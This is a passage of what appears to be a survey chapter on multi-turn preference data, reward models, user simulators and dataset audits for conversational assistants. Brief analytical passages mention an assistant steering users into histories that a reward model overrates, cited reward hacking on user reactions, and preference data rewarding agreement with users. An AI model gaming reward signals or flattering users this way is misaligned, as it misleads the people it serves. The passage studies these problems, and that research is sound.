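Here f measures how well the conversation has gone so far, and g measures how good the reply is at that point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the gap between two scores matters, so the chance that reply A beats reply B after the same history is

σ([f + g(A)] − [f + g(B)]) = σ(g(A) − g(B))

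If g is 2 for A and 1 for B, the result is σ(1), or about 0.73, whether f is 0, 50 or −50. Such comparisons therefore provide no evidence about f, however many there are.

The Glasgow tenant might ask for her letter after the assistant has found out where she lives, or after it has explained English law and she has had to correct it. Annotators could compare thousands of pairs of letters for each history. A reward model would learn which letters they preferred, but none of the labels would show that the first conversation had gone better. The model would still score the two histories differently, because it outputs a number for any text. It might rank them correctly by using what it had learned about good replies from other examples, but if it ranked them wrongly, nothing in the data would correct it.

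The missing f is often harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves the ideal assistant unchanged, as long as the assistant only chooses a reply to a given prompt. But f matters when the assistant's earlier replies help determine the history. If developers add up scores over a conversation, f counts towards the total, and the assistant can earn reward by steering users into histories that the reward model happens to overrate. The missing f also matters when someone uses a reward model to pick the better of two whole conversations.

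Comparing whole conversations fills most of this gap. If two conversations share only an opening message, only that message's score cancels, so the label is evidence about everything that follows. *InterMT* includes some human judgements of this kind.

### A clarifying question, with invented numbers

Now take the tenant's first message, which doesn't mention where she lives. Suppose half the people who send it live in England and half in Scotland. The assistant can explain English law at once or ask where she lives. The scores in this table are invented:

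| First reply | Score when judged at once | Whole conversation, England | Whole conversation, Scotland | Average of whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains English law | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Asks where she lives | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

An annotator who sees only the first reply will prefer the explanation to the question 73 per cent of the time, because the explanation contains an answer. Annotators who saw the finished conversations would prefer the one with the question 65 per cent of the time overall. They would prefer it 38 per cent of the time for tenants in England, who had to send an extra message without getting a better answer, and 92 per cent of the time for tenants in Scotland. Training on the immediate judgements would therefore teach the assistant to explain English law to everyone.

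Asking is not always the better choice. With these numbers, explaining English law would have the higher average if fewer than one tenant in six lived in Scotland.

This failure occurs because the immediate scores poorly predict what each reply leads to. The missing f does not contribute to it, since both replies follow the same message. If the labels reflected the averages of 1.5 and 2.5, ordinary pairs of single replies would teach the assistant to ask.

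*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from experiments with simulated users. A user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One assistant wrote code that also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another first asked what the user needed. A language model scoring the replies for helpfulness rated the code higher. When the researchers instead scored each reply by simulating the next few turns, the question scored clearly higher, and it led to code that passed every test.

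### Accuracy at later turns

Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a large set of held-out conversations from HH-RLHF. The models were somewhat more accurate at the first turn, and accuracy was nearly constant after that. If long histories made final-turn labels uninformative, the models should have kept getting worse at predicting them as conversations went on.

This is evidence against the worry that conversation history obscures the preference signal. A comparison at the fourth turn seems to be about as learnable as one at the second, so this worry gives developers no reason to discard later turns.

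But the test used pairs that share a history, so f cancels in the test as it does in training. A reward model could rate bad conversations above good ones and still get the same accuracy. The test also takes the crowdworkers' choices as correct. If they marked down useful questions at every turn, a model that had learned to do the same would have high accuracy at every turn. Accuracy could also stay constant across turns if the model mostly ignored the history and picked, say, the more detailed reply. Deleting the earlier turns and measuring accuracy again would help rule that out.

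### Pairs that differ over several turns

*MUSIC*, which researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind published in December 2025, is an attempt to supply the missing contrast without human labels. It builds each pair of conversations as follows:

1. Take a conversation from an existing preference dataset and keep a randomly chosen number of its opening turns.
2. Make two copies. In each, a language model playing the user writes the next message.
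3. In the copy that will be "chosen", a model playing the assistant answers normally.
4. In the copy that will be "rejected", the assistant model first invents a related but different request and answers that instead. The invented request is then thrown away, leaving a fluent reply that misses the point.
5. Repeat from the user's next message, for up to five turns.

The researchers started with the Skywork preference data, where most pairs are single-turn or differ only in the last reply. After removing long conversations, they had about 73,000 original pairs and added 31,000 new ones. They trained two reward models from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one on the original pairs and one on the original and new pairs together.

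To compare the reward models, they ran three-turn conversations in which an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each turn and a reward model picked one, a procedure called best-of-N. A judge then compared the finished conversations and preferred those guided by the model trained with the added pairs. This advantage generally grew with the number of candidates. The added pairs also raised accuracy on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test of reward models, from 85.7 to 87.2 per cent. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 78.6 to 82.5 per cent.

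Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both sides of the added conversations, played the user in the test and judged the results. The reward model may therefore have learned Gemini's preferences, which could differ from what people want in a conversation. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing with human judgements.

The experiment also doesn't show why the added pairs helped. It had no control with 31,000 extra single-turn pairs. Both reward models trained for the same number of steps, about 2.2 passes through the smaller dataset and 1.5 through the larger one, so the baseline had more chance to memorise its examples. The rejected conversations also contain an off-target answer at every turn, which a judge could spot from a single exchange. Learning to detect this fault could explain the improvement on single-turn reasoning.

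Best-of-N doesn't test whether a reward model can compare histories either, because all the candidates at a given turn follow the same history. The better results must come from better choices between replies, which depend on the part of the score that final-turn data can already teach. *MUSIC* shows that its added pairs can improve those choices, but a direct test of f would compare the reward models' rankings of finished conversations with people's rankings.

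### Labelling a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, kept the usual pair of replies but labelled them differently. They suspect, as Shani and colleagues argue, that annotators undervalue a question when they can't see what it leads to. Their "double-turn" labels therefore account for the next exchange.

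The researchers used short factual questions to which different people had given different answers. "Football", for instance, means different sports to different users. When a model proposed a clarifying question, simulated users replied according to the answer they had in mind, and the model then answered each of them. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer was scored by the share of users it satisfied straight away, and it won any tie. For example, if a direct answer suits two users in four and a clarifying question leads to the right answer for three, the question is labelled the better response.

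The main experiment compared ways of ranking the same candidate questions for DPO. The single-turn labels came from Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, measure how well the final answers matched the set of answers people had given.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to ask questions, no preference tuning | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
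| Preference tuning, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Preference tuning, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training on single-turn labels improved one model and made little difference to the others. Models trained on double-turn labels scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than those trained on single-turn labels. Since the candidate questions and the training method were the same, this is good evidence that comparing single replies can teach a conversational skill if the labels account for later turns.

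Some of the gain probably has another source. The double-turn labels relied on known correct answers, which Starling did not have. The simulated users also had access to the desired answer, so their replies could contain hints, although the researchers excluded replies that stated it outright. Hints might help explain why scores also rose on questions with only one accepted answer, from 31.0 to 38.3 for Llama 2.

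Teaching a model when to ask was harder. All the systems in the table asked a question every time. When the researchers let the Llama 2 version choose whether to ask, it answered directly 44 per cent of the time and scored 24.3, below the 32.8 it reached by always asking. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for random choices. It was better at recognising when its own direct answer would be enough, doing so 61.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for random choices.

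### Learning which conversations win

Shani and colleagues' method for learning from whole conversations, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), aims to find an assistant that no alternative would beat more than half the time, with the usual penalty for drift. Leaving out the penalty, this means choosing the assistant π that maximises the minimum of Pr(π beats π′) over all rivals π′.

During training, the current assistant holds two conversations from the same opening message, and a preference model estimates which is better. A second model learns to predict, from any point in a conversation, how likely that conversation is to win once finished. A reply gets credit when it raises the predicted chance of winning. The two conversations share only the opening message, so a reply has to lead to a conversation that compares well with quite different ones, not just beat the other possible replies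 at that turn.

The main test was a simulated lesson in which a teacher doesn't know how the student likes to learn. Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences and judged the final comparison. The best version of MTPO beat ordinary reinforcement learning on turn-by-turn preferences at least 93 per cent of the time with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 72 per cent of the time with a 770-million-parameter model.

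Much of that success came from the algorithm. When the researchers trained a standard reward model on labels for whole conversations and used it in the usual way, the smaller teacher beat its turn-by-turn counterpart only 55 per cent of the time, though the larger one won 82 per cent of the time.

Another of their baselines, which is relevant to the double-turn idea, took two replies at one turn, continued both conversations to the end, and labelled the replies according to which conversation turned out better. This did no better than asking the judge to guess each reply's effect, winning 48.5 per cent of comparisons against it. The researchers think such labels go out of date because a reply's value depends on what the assistant does next, which changes during training. Zhang, Knox and Choi may have avoided much of this problem because their conversations ended after one question, and a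 separate model with fixed behaviour gave the final answer.

In a second environment, the assistant was a car dealer trying to get a high price. Shani and colleagues point out that a high opening demand may look like a bad reply but work as part of a strategy. MTPO learned only from preferences between whole conversations and scored 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 from training directly on the sale price. A customer might have preferred the other conversation, so someone still has to decide whose goals the comparison should reflect.

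### Practising on the assistant's own histories

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, describe a problem with the conversation histories, separate from the labels. In most final-turn data, another model wrote the earlier replies. An assistant trained on those histories learns to continue from another model's replies, but in use it has to continue from its own, including any that contain mistakes.

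Their method, REFUEL, has the current assistant talk to a simulated user. It picks one turn at random, generates two replies there, and continues both conversations to the end. A reward model scores each finished conversation. Training then adjusts the assistant so that

(1/η) × [log(new probability of A / old probability of A) − log(new probability of B / old probability of B)]

comes as close as possible to the difference between the two conversation scores. The number η controls the size of the change. In the tenant example, asking leads to a conversation worth 0.5 less in England and 2.5 more in Scotland, an average gain of 1. With η set to 1, training would aim to multiply the odds of asking rather than explaining by e, or about 2.7.

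The shared history cancels here too, but this time it does no harm, because improving the choice at one turn requires only an estimate of how much better one reply is than another in the long run. REFUEL repeats the process with new conversations, which also keeps the estimates from becoming outdated.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in this way, with Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. GPT-4 compared each assistant's replies with those of the original 8B model at every turn of 500 test conversations. REBEL, in the table, is the single-turn method that REFUEL extends.

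| Assistant | Win rate, turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average, turns 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last reply only, histories from the dataset | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, last reply only, its own histories | 55.2 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, looking ahead, histories from the dataset | 58.3 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, looking ahead, its own histories | 54.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
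| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 70.4 | 61.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

REFUEL did best of the trained 8B models after the opening turns, and scored higher than the much larger Llama at turns 4 and 5, though not on average. But comparing only final replies worked nearly as well at turn 5 when the assistant was trained on histories from its own conversations. Using those histories alone raised the win rate from 48.4% to 57.8%. Taking later turns into account as well raised it to 59.4%, but with 500 conversations, chance could easily produce that further difference.

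These results suggest that a good part of the weakness of final-turn data comes from who wrote the history. An ordinary open dataset can't solve this problem, because its histories are written before training begins. Meta's and Anthropic's practice of collecting comparisons on their latest models would reduce the mismatch.

REFUEL used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to score finished conversations that could differ at several turns. If ArmoRM had learned mainly from final-turn comparisons, its ranking of those conversations would depend partly on the f that such data leaves undetermined. GPT-4's separate judgement is some reassurance that the rankings were useful.

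### Scoring a reply by its likely future

*CollabLLM* uses the most explicit objective of this kind. The value of a reply is the expected score of the conversation after it, averaged over simulated continuations:

value(reply) = average of [task success − length penalty + interactivity]

Task success depends on the final product, such as whether code passes its tests. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to 1, and a language model rates interactivity between 0 and 1. To save computation, the researchers simulate only a few turns ahead, and two turns gave a good balance between computation and performance. Scoring only the immediate reply did worse, even when the score had the same components.

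Wu and colleagues report that their best version of Llama 3.1 8B improved task performance by 18.5 per cent and interactivity by 46.3 per cent on average, compared with the same model prompted to ask questions. These are relative gains. Accuracy on hard maths problems, for example, rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent. The gain in interactivity is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the model partly to be interactive.

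They then had 201 crowdworkers write documents with one of the assistants. User satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time. This is better evidence than another simulation, but the study had no assistant trained on immediate rewards, so we can't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of training on these writing tasks.

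Some participants complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. A similar problem appeared in a test with ambiguous and clear questions. The trained model asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent, but it answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent.

### Giving credit to individual turns

Newer methods try to divide the credit for a conversation among its replies. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that scoring intermediate steps, in some cases with up to 800,000 human labels, has led to progress in mathematical reasoning, but that this works because the steps can be checked. There is no correct answer against which to check a sympathetic remark or a request for more detail.

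Trying every alternative at every turn would identify the useful replies, but it quickly becomes impractical, since two options at each of ten turns make 1,024 conversations. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support dialogue, avoids this by combining a score for the immediate reply with the total over the rest of the conversation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses the user's next reaction as credit for the messages just before it, together with a verified reward for completing the task. This needs no extra simulated continuations, but reactions can be misleading. The paper cites earlier work in which training on real users' reactions led to reward hacking when it optimized too strongly for them.

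*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closest to reconciling conversation-level goals with judgements of single replies. It learns from logged conversations to predict the eventual outcome of each reply, such as whether a support problem gets solved. It then uses that prediction as the score in ordinary single-turn reinforcement learning, collects new conversations and repeats the process. As with final-turn data, the assistant learns from competing replies to the same conversation history, but each reply is scored on how the conversation is predicted to end.

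Such a forecast depends on how users behave. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains assistants to maximise a rating averaged over all the turns of a simulated conversation, and finds that they satisfy the most items on a checklist of users' requirements when the simulator has also been trained for its role. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the simulator in a study with 283 people. They gave assistants one reward for each whole conversation and changed only the simulated user. An assistant trained with a language model prompted to act like a user earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51 per cent of the time. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages 58 per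 cent of the time.

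## Whether multi-turn data must come from people

Suh and colleagues found an advantage in training a simulator on real users' messages, which suggests that real conversations are useful somewhere in the process. Developers can pay annotators to talk to a model, but they can also reuse the logs of a working chatbot or have a model write the user's side.

### Paying people to hold conversations

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023, began with a survey about each participant's background and how they thought a language model should behave. The researchers then asked everyone for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Each conversation went like this:

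1. The participant wrote an opening message, and up to four models, out of 21 in the study, answered in about 50 words or fewer.
2. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it.
3. The top-rated model took over. The participant wrote another message and rated two replies from that model.
4. The participant could stop there or continue for up to ten turns.

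PRISM's 8,011 conversations average 3.4 turns, so about 70 per cent of the 27,172 judged turns follow an earlier exchange. But the replies differ least in these later turns. When Zhang and colleagues tested how well models could learn values from PRISM, they used only the opening turns.

Zhang and colleagues collected their own dataset, Community Alignment, in two waves in 2025.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
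|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Pay per hour | £9 | $28 to $90, depending on country and education |
| Amount of data | 27,172 judged turns | 233,319 comparisons |
| Turns per conversation | 2 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Replies per turn | Up to four, then two | Four |
| Source of replies | 21 models, then the participant's favourite | Llama 3.3 70B |
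| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |

Annotators for Community Alignment started with prompts that the researchers had prepared and later wrote their own. From the second turn onwards, they wrote every message themselves. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the data shows how much people disagree about the same replies.

Llama's replies are deliberately varied at every turn, though the opening turn also included one ordinary reply. This avoids PRISM's problem with later turns and shows that a dataset can have several turns with real contrast at each one. The drawback is that many replies are unlike what an assistant would normally write.

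The usual problems of crowdwork remained despite good pay. Zhang and colleagues gave every annotator practice tasks, including some where only one reply was relevant to the prompt, and removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, and 69 per cent of the annotators in India were men. Annotators also needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices, so people who spoke only Hindi or Portuguese could not take part. Zhang and colleagues selected 2,215 people who roughly match target figures for age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not match education as well.

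### When the prompt-writer is also the judge

In both datasets, the person who wrote a message usually judged the replies to it, because the conversation can't continue until somebody has chosen between them. Lambert warns in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that this risks rewarding agreement.

Suppose the Glasgow tenant writes that her landlord has obviously broken the law. One reply agrees, and the other says it depends on how long the heating has been off. She may prefer the first because it takes her side, while a stranger judging the same replies would have less reason to prefer it. If she chooses it, that reply becomes part of the conversation, and her next message may build on it.

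Developers could test this by having outsiders relabel a sample of finished conversations. If the original annotators chose the agreeing reply much more often than the outsiders did, that would support the worry. Some of the difference might be legitimate, though, because the outsiders would not know everything the user wanted.

*InterMT* divides the work between models and people more completely. Language models wrote both sides of its conversations, and paid annotators then rated each turn on four qualities and the whole conversation on five, including whether the assistant kept track of the context. Language models also rated the same material. They agreed with people about 60 per cent of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. AI labels may therefore be least reliable for conversation-level judgements, which take people the most time. Part of the drop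 could reflect how hard whole conversations are to judge, since people may also agree with one another less about them.

### Turning complaints into preference pairs

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes don't label its replies, but they do sometimes complain. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used such complaints to build 20,281 preference pairs from WildChat:

1. GPT-4 read the users' messages in 148,715 multi-turn conversations and marked signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and of dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise the answer.
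2. Where a user was dissatisfied, the researchers took the conversation up to the offending reply as the prompt and that reply as the rejected one.
3. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, such as a more concise answer.
4. GPT-4 wrote a new reply that followed this summary, and the researchers labelled it as preferred.

Only the rejected reply in each pair comes from the real conversation, because the user never saw the preferred one. In a second version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both replies, using the summary only for the preferred one.

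The method could also teach the wrong lesson when a complaint contains new information. If the tenant objects that she lives in Scotland, GPT-4 can write a reply about Scottish law. But the prompt stops before she mentions Scotland, so the pair would reward the assistant for guessing where she lives when it should have asked.

Shi and colleagues checked several steps against human judgement. GPT-4 matched people's labels for dissatisfaction moderately well, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, about as well as people matched one another. In another check, a little over 70 per cent of GPT-4's new replies fitted the user's summarised preferences better than the originals did. The researchers kept the remaining pairs too, so a substantial minority of the pairs may not show what the user wanted.

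They then trained three small models on WildFeedback and compared them with versions trained on UltraFeedback prompts with newly generated replies. On held-out WildFeedback conversations, Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback won 45.5 per cent of comparisons and lost 38.8 per cent. Its win rate rose to 50.8 per cent when the judge, GPT-4, also saw the summary of what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues say WildFeedback also consistently did better on public benchmarks, but their results include exceptions, such as Qwen 2 trained on GPT-4's replies, which scored 7.60 on MT-Bench with WildFeedback and 7.66 with UltraFeedback.

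These results don't isolate the value of the complaints, because either WildFeedback's real user prompts or its much longer histories could also explain the gains. A later paper, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), found that training on the content of users' feedback helped on MT-Bench's short questions but not on the longer and harder ones in WildBench, which come from real conversations. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses follow-up messages to adapt an assistant to its user, suggests that the signal is noisy partly because a follow-up may move the task forward without criticising the last reply, and partly because users' goals can change.

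### Who is missing from the logs

About 9 per cent of the WildChat conversations contained a sign of dissatisfaction, and under 4 per cent contained a sign of satisfaction. Shi and colleagues report that 12.8 per cent contained one or the other, but they added the two groups together, which counts any conversation with both signs twice. Most users left no usable feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that their data over-represents unhappy users.

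Some of the most important failures probably never appear. If the tenant doesn't know that Scotland has its own housing law, she will thank the assistant for its advice on English law and end the conversation. People who don't use chatbots are missing too.

Users may also object to correct answers. The resulting pair then marks the correct answer as rejected, so training on logs could still reward agreement with users. Other users ask for harmful material, so Shi and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep its new replies safe, but they say this precaution is not foolproof.

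### Consent and privacy

Paid studies can ask for consent directly. Kirk and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, obtained informed consent, replaced participants' identities with codes and searched the conversations for identifying details. Their terms of use forbid anyone from trying to identify participants. Kirk and colleagues still warn of privacy risks, because people discussed sensitive subjects. The profile attached to each rating lets researchers study whose preferences PRISM contains, but it could also make a participant easier to recognise. Zhang and colleagues asked their annotators not to type any personal details.

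WildChat's users gave their own consent, but they couldn't consent for everyone they wrote about. The tenant's messages contain details about her landlord and her baby, and the landlord did not consent. People also tell a chatbot things they might not tell a researcher, which makes logs both valuable and risky.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) gives privacy as one argument for simulated users. This argument is strongest for simulators that work from instructions alone. Training a simulator on real messages still requires people's conversations, and language models can memorise parts of their training data.

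### Having a model play the user

Developers often use a user simulator instead of the self-talk that Graf and colleagues used for part of their data. The simulator is usually a separate model with a goal that isn't shown to the assistant, so the assistant has to infer it.

Suh and colleagues took the simulated users' goals from WildChat conversations and let each exchange run for up to five turns. They trained one assistant with each of four simulators, then tested the assistants on WildBench, where other language models judged the replies. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

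| Simulated user in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Language model told to act as a user | 55% |
| The same, with a real user's opening message | 60% |
| Language model told to act as a user with a given personality | 61% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68% |

A larger role-playing model hardly helped, reaching 63 per cent, while a larger fine-tuned simulator reached 75 per cent. WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned simulators somewhat, because its conversations come from the same log as their training data. But the researchers' study with people found a difference in the same direction.

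The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did much better than the one trained with the basic role-player at creative writing, role play and editing, but there was no clear difference in maths or coding. A crude simulated user may be good enough for tasks with right or wrong answers.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with the users in 1,000 real conversations, in each of which someone spent at least four turns on one task. Each simulator attempted the same tasks with a chatbot. The real users wrote about 150 words per conversation. The six simulators that worked from instructions wrote between 309 and 2,102 words, gave much more praise, and revealed more about their relationships, past and plans. Giving them a detailed persona made them reveal even more.

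Training gives an assistant little reason to learn to ask questions if its users volunteer everything. A simulated tenant might say in her first message that she rents in Glasgow and has a baby, while the real tenant says so only after the assistant has made a mistake.

The seventh simulator, UserLM, was closest to real users overall. Liu, Yun and colleagues expected it to have an advantage because it was trained on WildChat, which also supplied some of the test conversations. But it wrote only 90 words per conversation and used a much narrower vocabulary than real users, and its expressions of sadness did not vary between subjects as theirs did.

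UserLM did far worse in another study. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks with the same assistant. They combined measures of behaviour, task success and users' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, the best simulator scored 76.0, and UserLM scored 62.0. One likely reason is that UserLM learned from open-ended chats, where users rarely have to supply details such as an order number. If so, training on real messages helps a simulator mainly in situations like the ones the messages came from.

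The simulators in this study were generally too cooperative. They gave their information early, seldom seemed unsure, and adjusted without complaint when the assistant made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. The assistant therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with human ones, and the simulators also rated it too highly. The human customers were paid participants following a script, so customers with their own money at stake may differ even more from the simulators.

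Simulators are improving. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator trained on 13 kinds of realistic behaviour. The training raised its score from 73.9 to 80.2 on what appears to be the same index. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. Combining pairs of simulators that behave differently started to reduce the gap.

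However, automatic scores can hide the gap. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model scored simulated users 0.85 for quality and a set of reference dialogues 0.77. The paper attributes the difference mostly to the simulators' longer and more elaborate conversations, and warns against concluding that the simulated users were more human.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulators can be an effective and cheap substitute for people when testing assistants. This is compatible with the other findings, because a simulator that is too easy on every assistant might still rank them correctly, but an assistant trained with it would adapt to easy users.

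### What each source costs and what only it can supply

PRISM was cheap by industry standards. At £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, 1,500 people would cost about £15,750, or 58p per judged turn, before platform fees and the researchers' time. Lambert describes a data-company contract of around $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. These contracts typically last about six weeks, and buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches than of later ones.

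Synthetic data costs far less than human data. For *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues made about 105,000 preference pairs, each with a conversation of one to three turns, for $1,068. Generating the conversations cost less than $16, and nearly all the rest went to having a language model judge each pair 32 times. Extra turns are therefore almost free when a model writes the user's messages, at least with the small model they used.

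Each source also offers something the others can't easily provide. Paid annotators can describe themselves, explain their choices and judge replies that developers have designed to differ. Logs contain problems that people actually had, including ones researchers might not think of. Developers can replay a simulated conversation from the tenant's first message, give a different reply and see what happens next, which they can't do with a person who has already read the first reply.

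Banerjee and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct comparison of human and synthetic preference data. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind separately, spending the same amount on human data as on synthetic data. They estimated that a human sample cost $1.30, so $1,000 bought 769 human samples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The human estimate may be too high, because it comes from the cost of Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, which often contained more than one comparison. Even at half that cost, a human sample would be more than 60 times as expensive as a synthetic one.

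On requests for help, synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where the researchers tried both, and the first few hundred dollars' worth gave most of its benefit. Human labels from HelpSteer3 became competitive only at $13,000, where they beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. The source of the human data mattered a great deal, since training on SHP's Reddit votes made all three models worse. Mixing human and synthetic data generally did no better than using the stronger one alone.

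This experiment doesn't show whether multi-turn data must come from people. The human and synthetic datasets differed in their prompts, replies, judges and cost, and the researchers didn't test the effect of turns separately. A language model also judged the results, although it agreed with two human reviewers nearly as often as they agreed with each other. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with people, but they compared one kind of simulated user with another, and language models supplied all the rewards.

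A direct test would collect the same number of conversations from people and from simulators, starting from the same opening messages. The same annotators would label both sets. One assistant would be trained on each set, and people would then use both assistants without knowing which was which.

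## Which values and habits the datasets reward

Annotators' labels determine which replies an assistant learns to favour. Nobody can read several hundred thousand comparisons, so researchers have used language models to audit the datasets and describe what annotators tended to choose.

### Counting values

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) asked which human values appear in the data. They searched nine journals of philosophy, ethics and science studies for papers on human value, and grouped the themes they found into seven categories. Five researchers then read 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF and put each into one category. On a trial set of 200 texts, their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

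The researchers used these labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model often used for sorting text into categories. They ran it on the chosen and rejected versions of every HH-RLHF record, on OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, and on Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with one answer each. The table shows the two most common values in HH-RLHF and the rarest.

| Value | HH-RLHF sample, labelled by hand | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
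|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Information seeking | 37.0% | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

"Information seeking" covers facts that someone wants to use straight away, such as where to get a flu vaccination. "Wisdom and knowledge" covers questions asked for understanding, such as which branch of the military has the most personnel. The difference between them is small, but together they make up about two-thirds of HH-RLHF and over 80 per cent of the other two datasets. Djuhera and colleagues' audit likewise found that requests for information were the largest group in four other datasets.

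These categories mostly describe what a conversation is about. A request to buy a slave counts under justice, although the assistant only asks whether the user is sure. Obi and colleagues also found a "chosen" reply, counted under civility and tolerance, that went along with a request to make society less beneficial to women. A dataset with 1,000 comparisons about cruelty to animals would have the same count whether annotators always picked the kinder reply or never did.

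Comparing the classifier's results for the chosen and rejected columns could in principle reveal a preference. In HH-RLHF the results are almost identical, but the classifier could hardly have found a difference, because the two versions of a record are the same up to the last reply and it processed at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, of each. If it used the beginning of each text, as such classifiers usually do, its input was often the same for both. For WebGPT, the researchers classified the first of the two answers, whether or not raters had preferred it.

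Obi and colleagues worry mainly about coverage, because a dataset with few conversations about justice can't show how annotators would judge the many different cases that involve it. That seems right, but it is a finding about prompts and doesn't show what the annotators rewarded.

### From two replies to a reason for the choice

An audit of preferences has to compare the two replies. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles that lets a language model reproduce the annotators' choices. Movva and colleagues instead start from differences in the text. They call a feature that predicts the label an *expressed preference*, and they find such features in five steps:

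1. Convert each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. Subtract one reply's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two replies differ.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few ingredients. It learns 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A positive value means that reply A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that reply B does.
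4. Have GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature is strong and describe it in a few words, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match its values better than chance.
5. Estimate how well the feature predicts the choice, using

Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The last term controls for length, because annotators often choose longer replies. Without it, any feature common in long replies would look popular. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is the difference between reply A's win rate when A has the feature and its win rate when reply B has it, with length held constant. If the change for refusing is −31 points, a refusal wins roughly 34 or 35 times in 100 against a reply of the same length that doesn't refuse.

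Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because correctness may decide those comparisons. To check the features, they compared them with explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. About 60 per cent of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features. The method also found more useful features than *Inverse Constitutional AI* did. Across five datasets, 43 of its top 50 features predicted choices independently of the others, compared with 28 of the top 50 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*.

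The features explain much more of the choices in some datasets than in others. On Chatbot Arena, they achieve 93 per cent of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. On HH-RLHF they achieve only 30 per cent, so most of what a reward model learns from that dataset has not yet been described.

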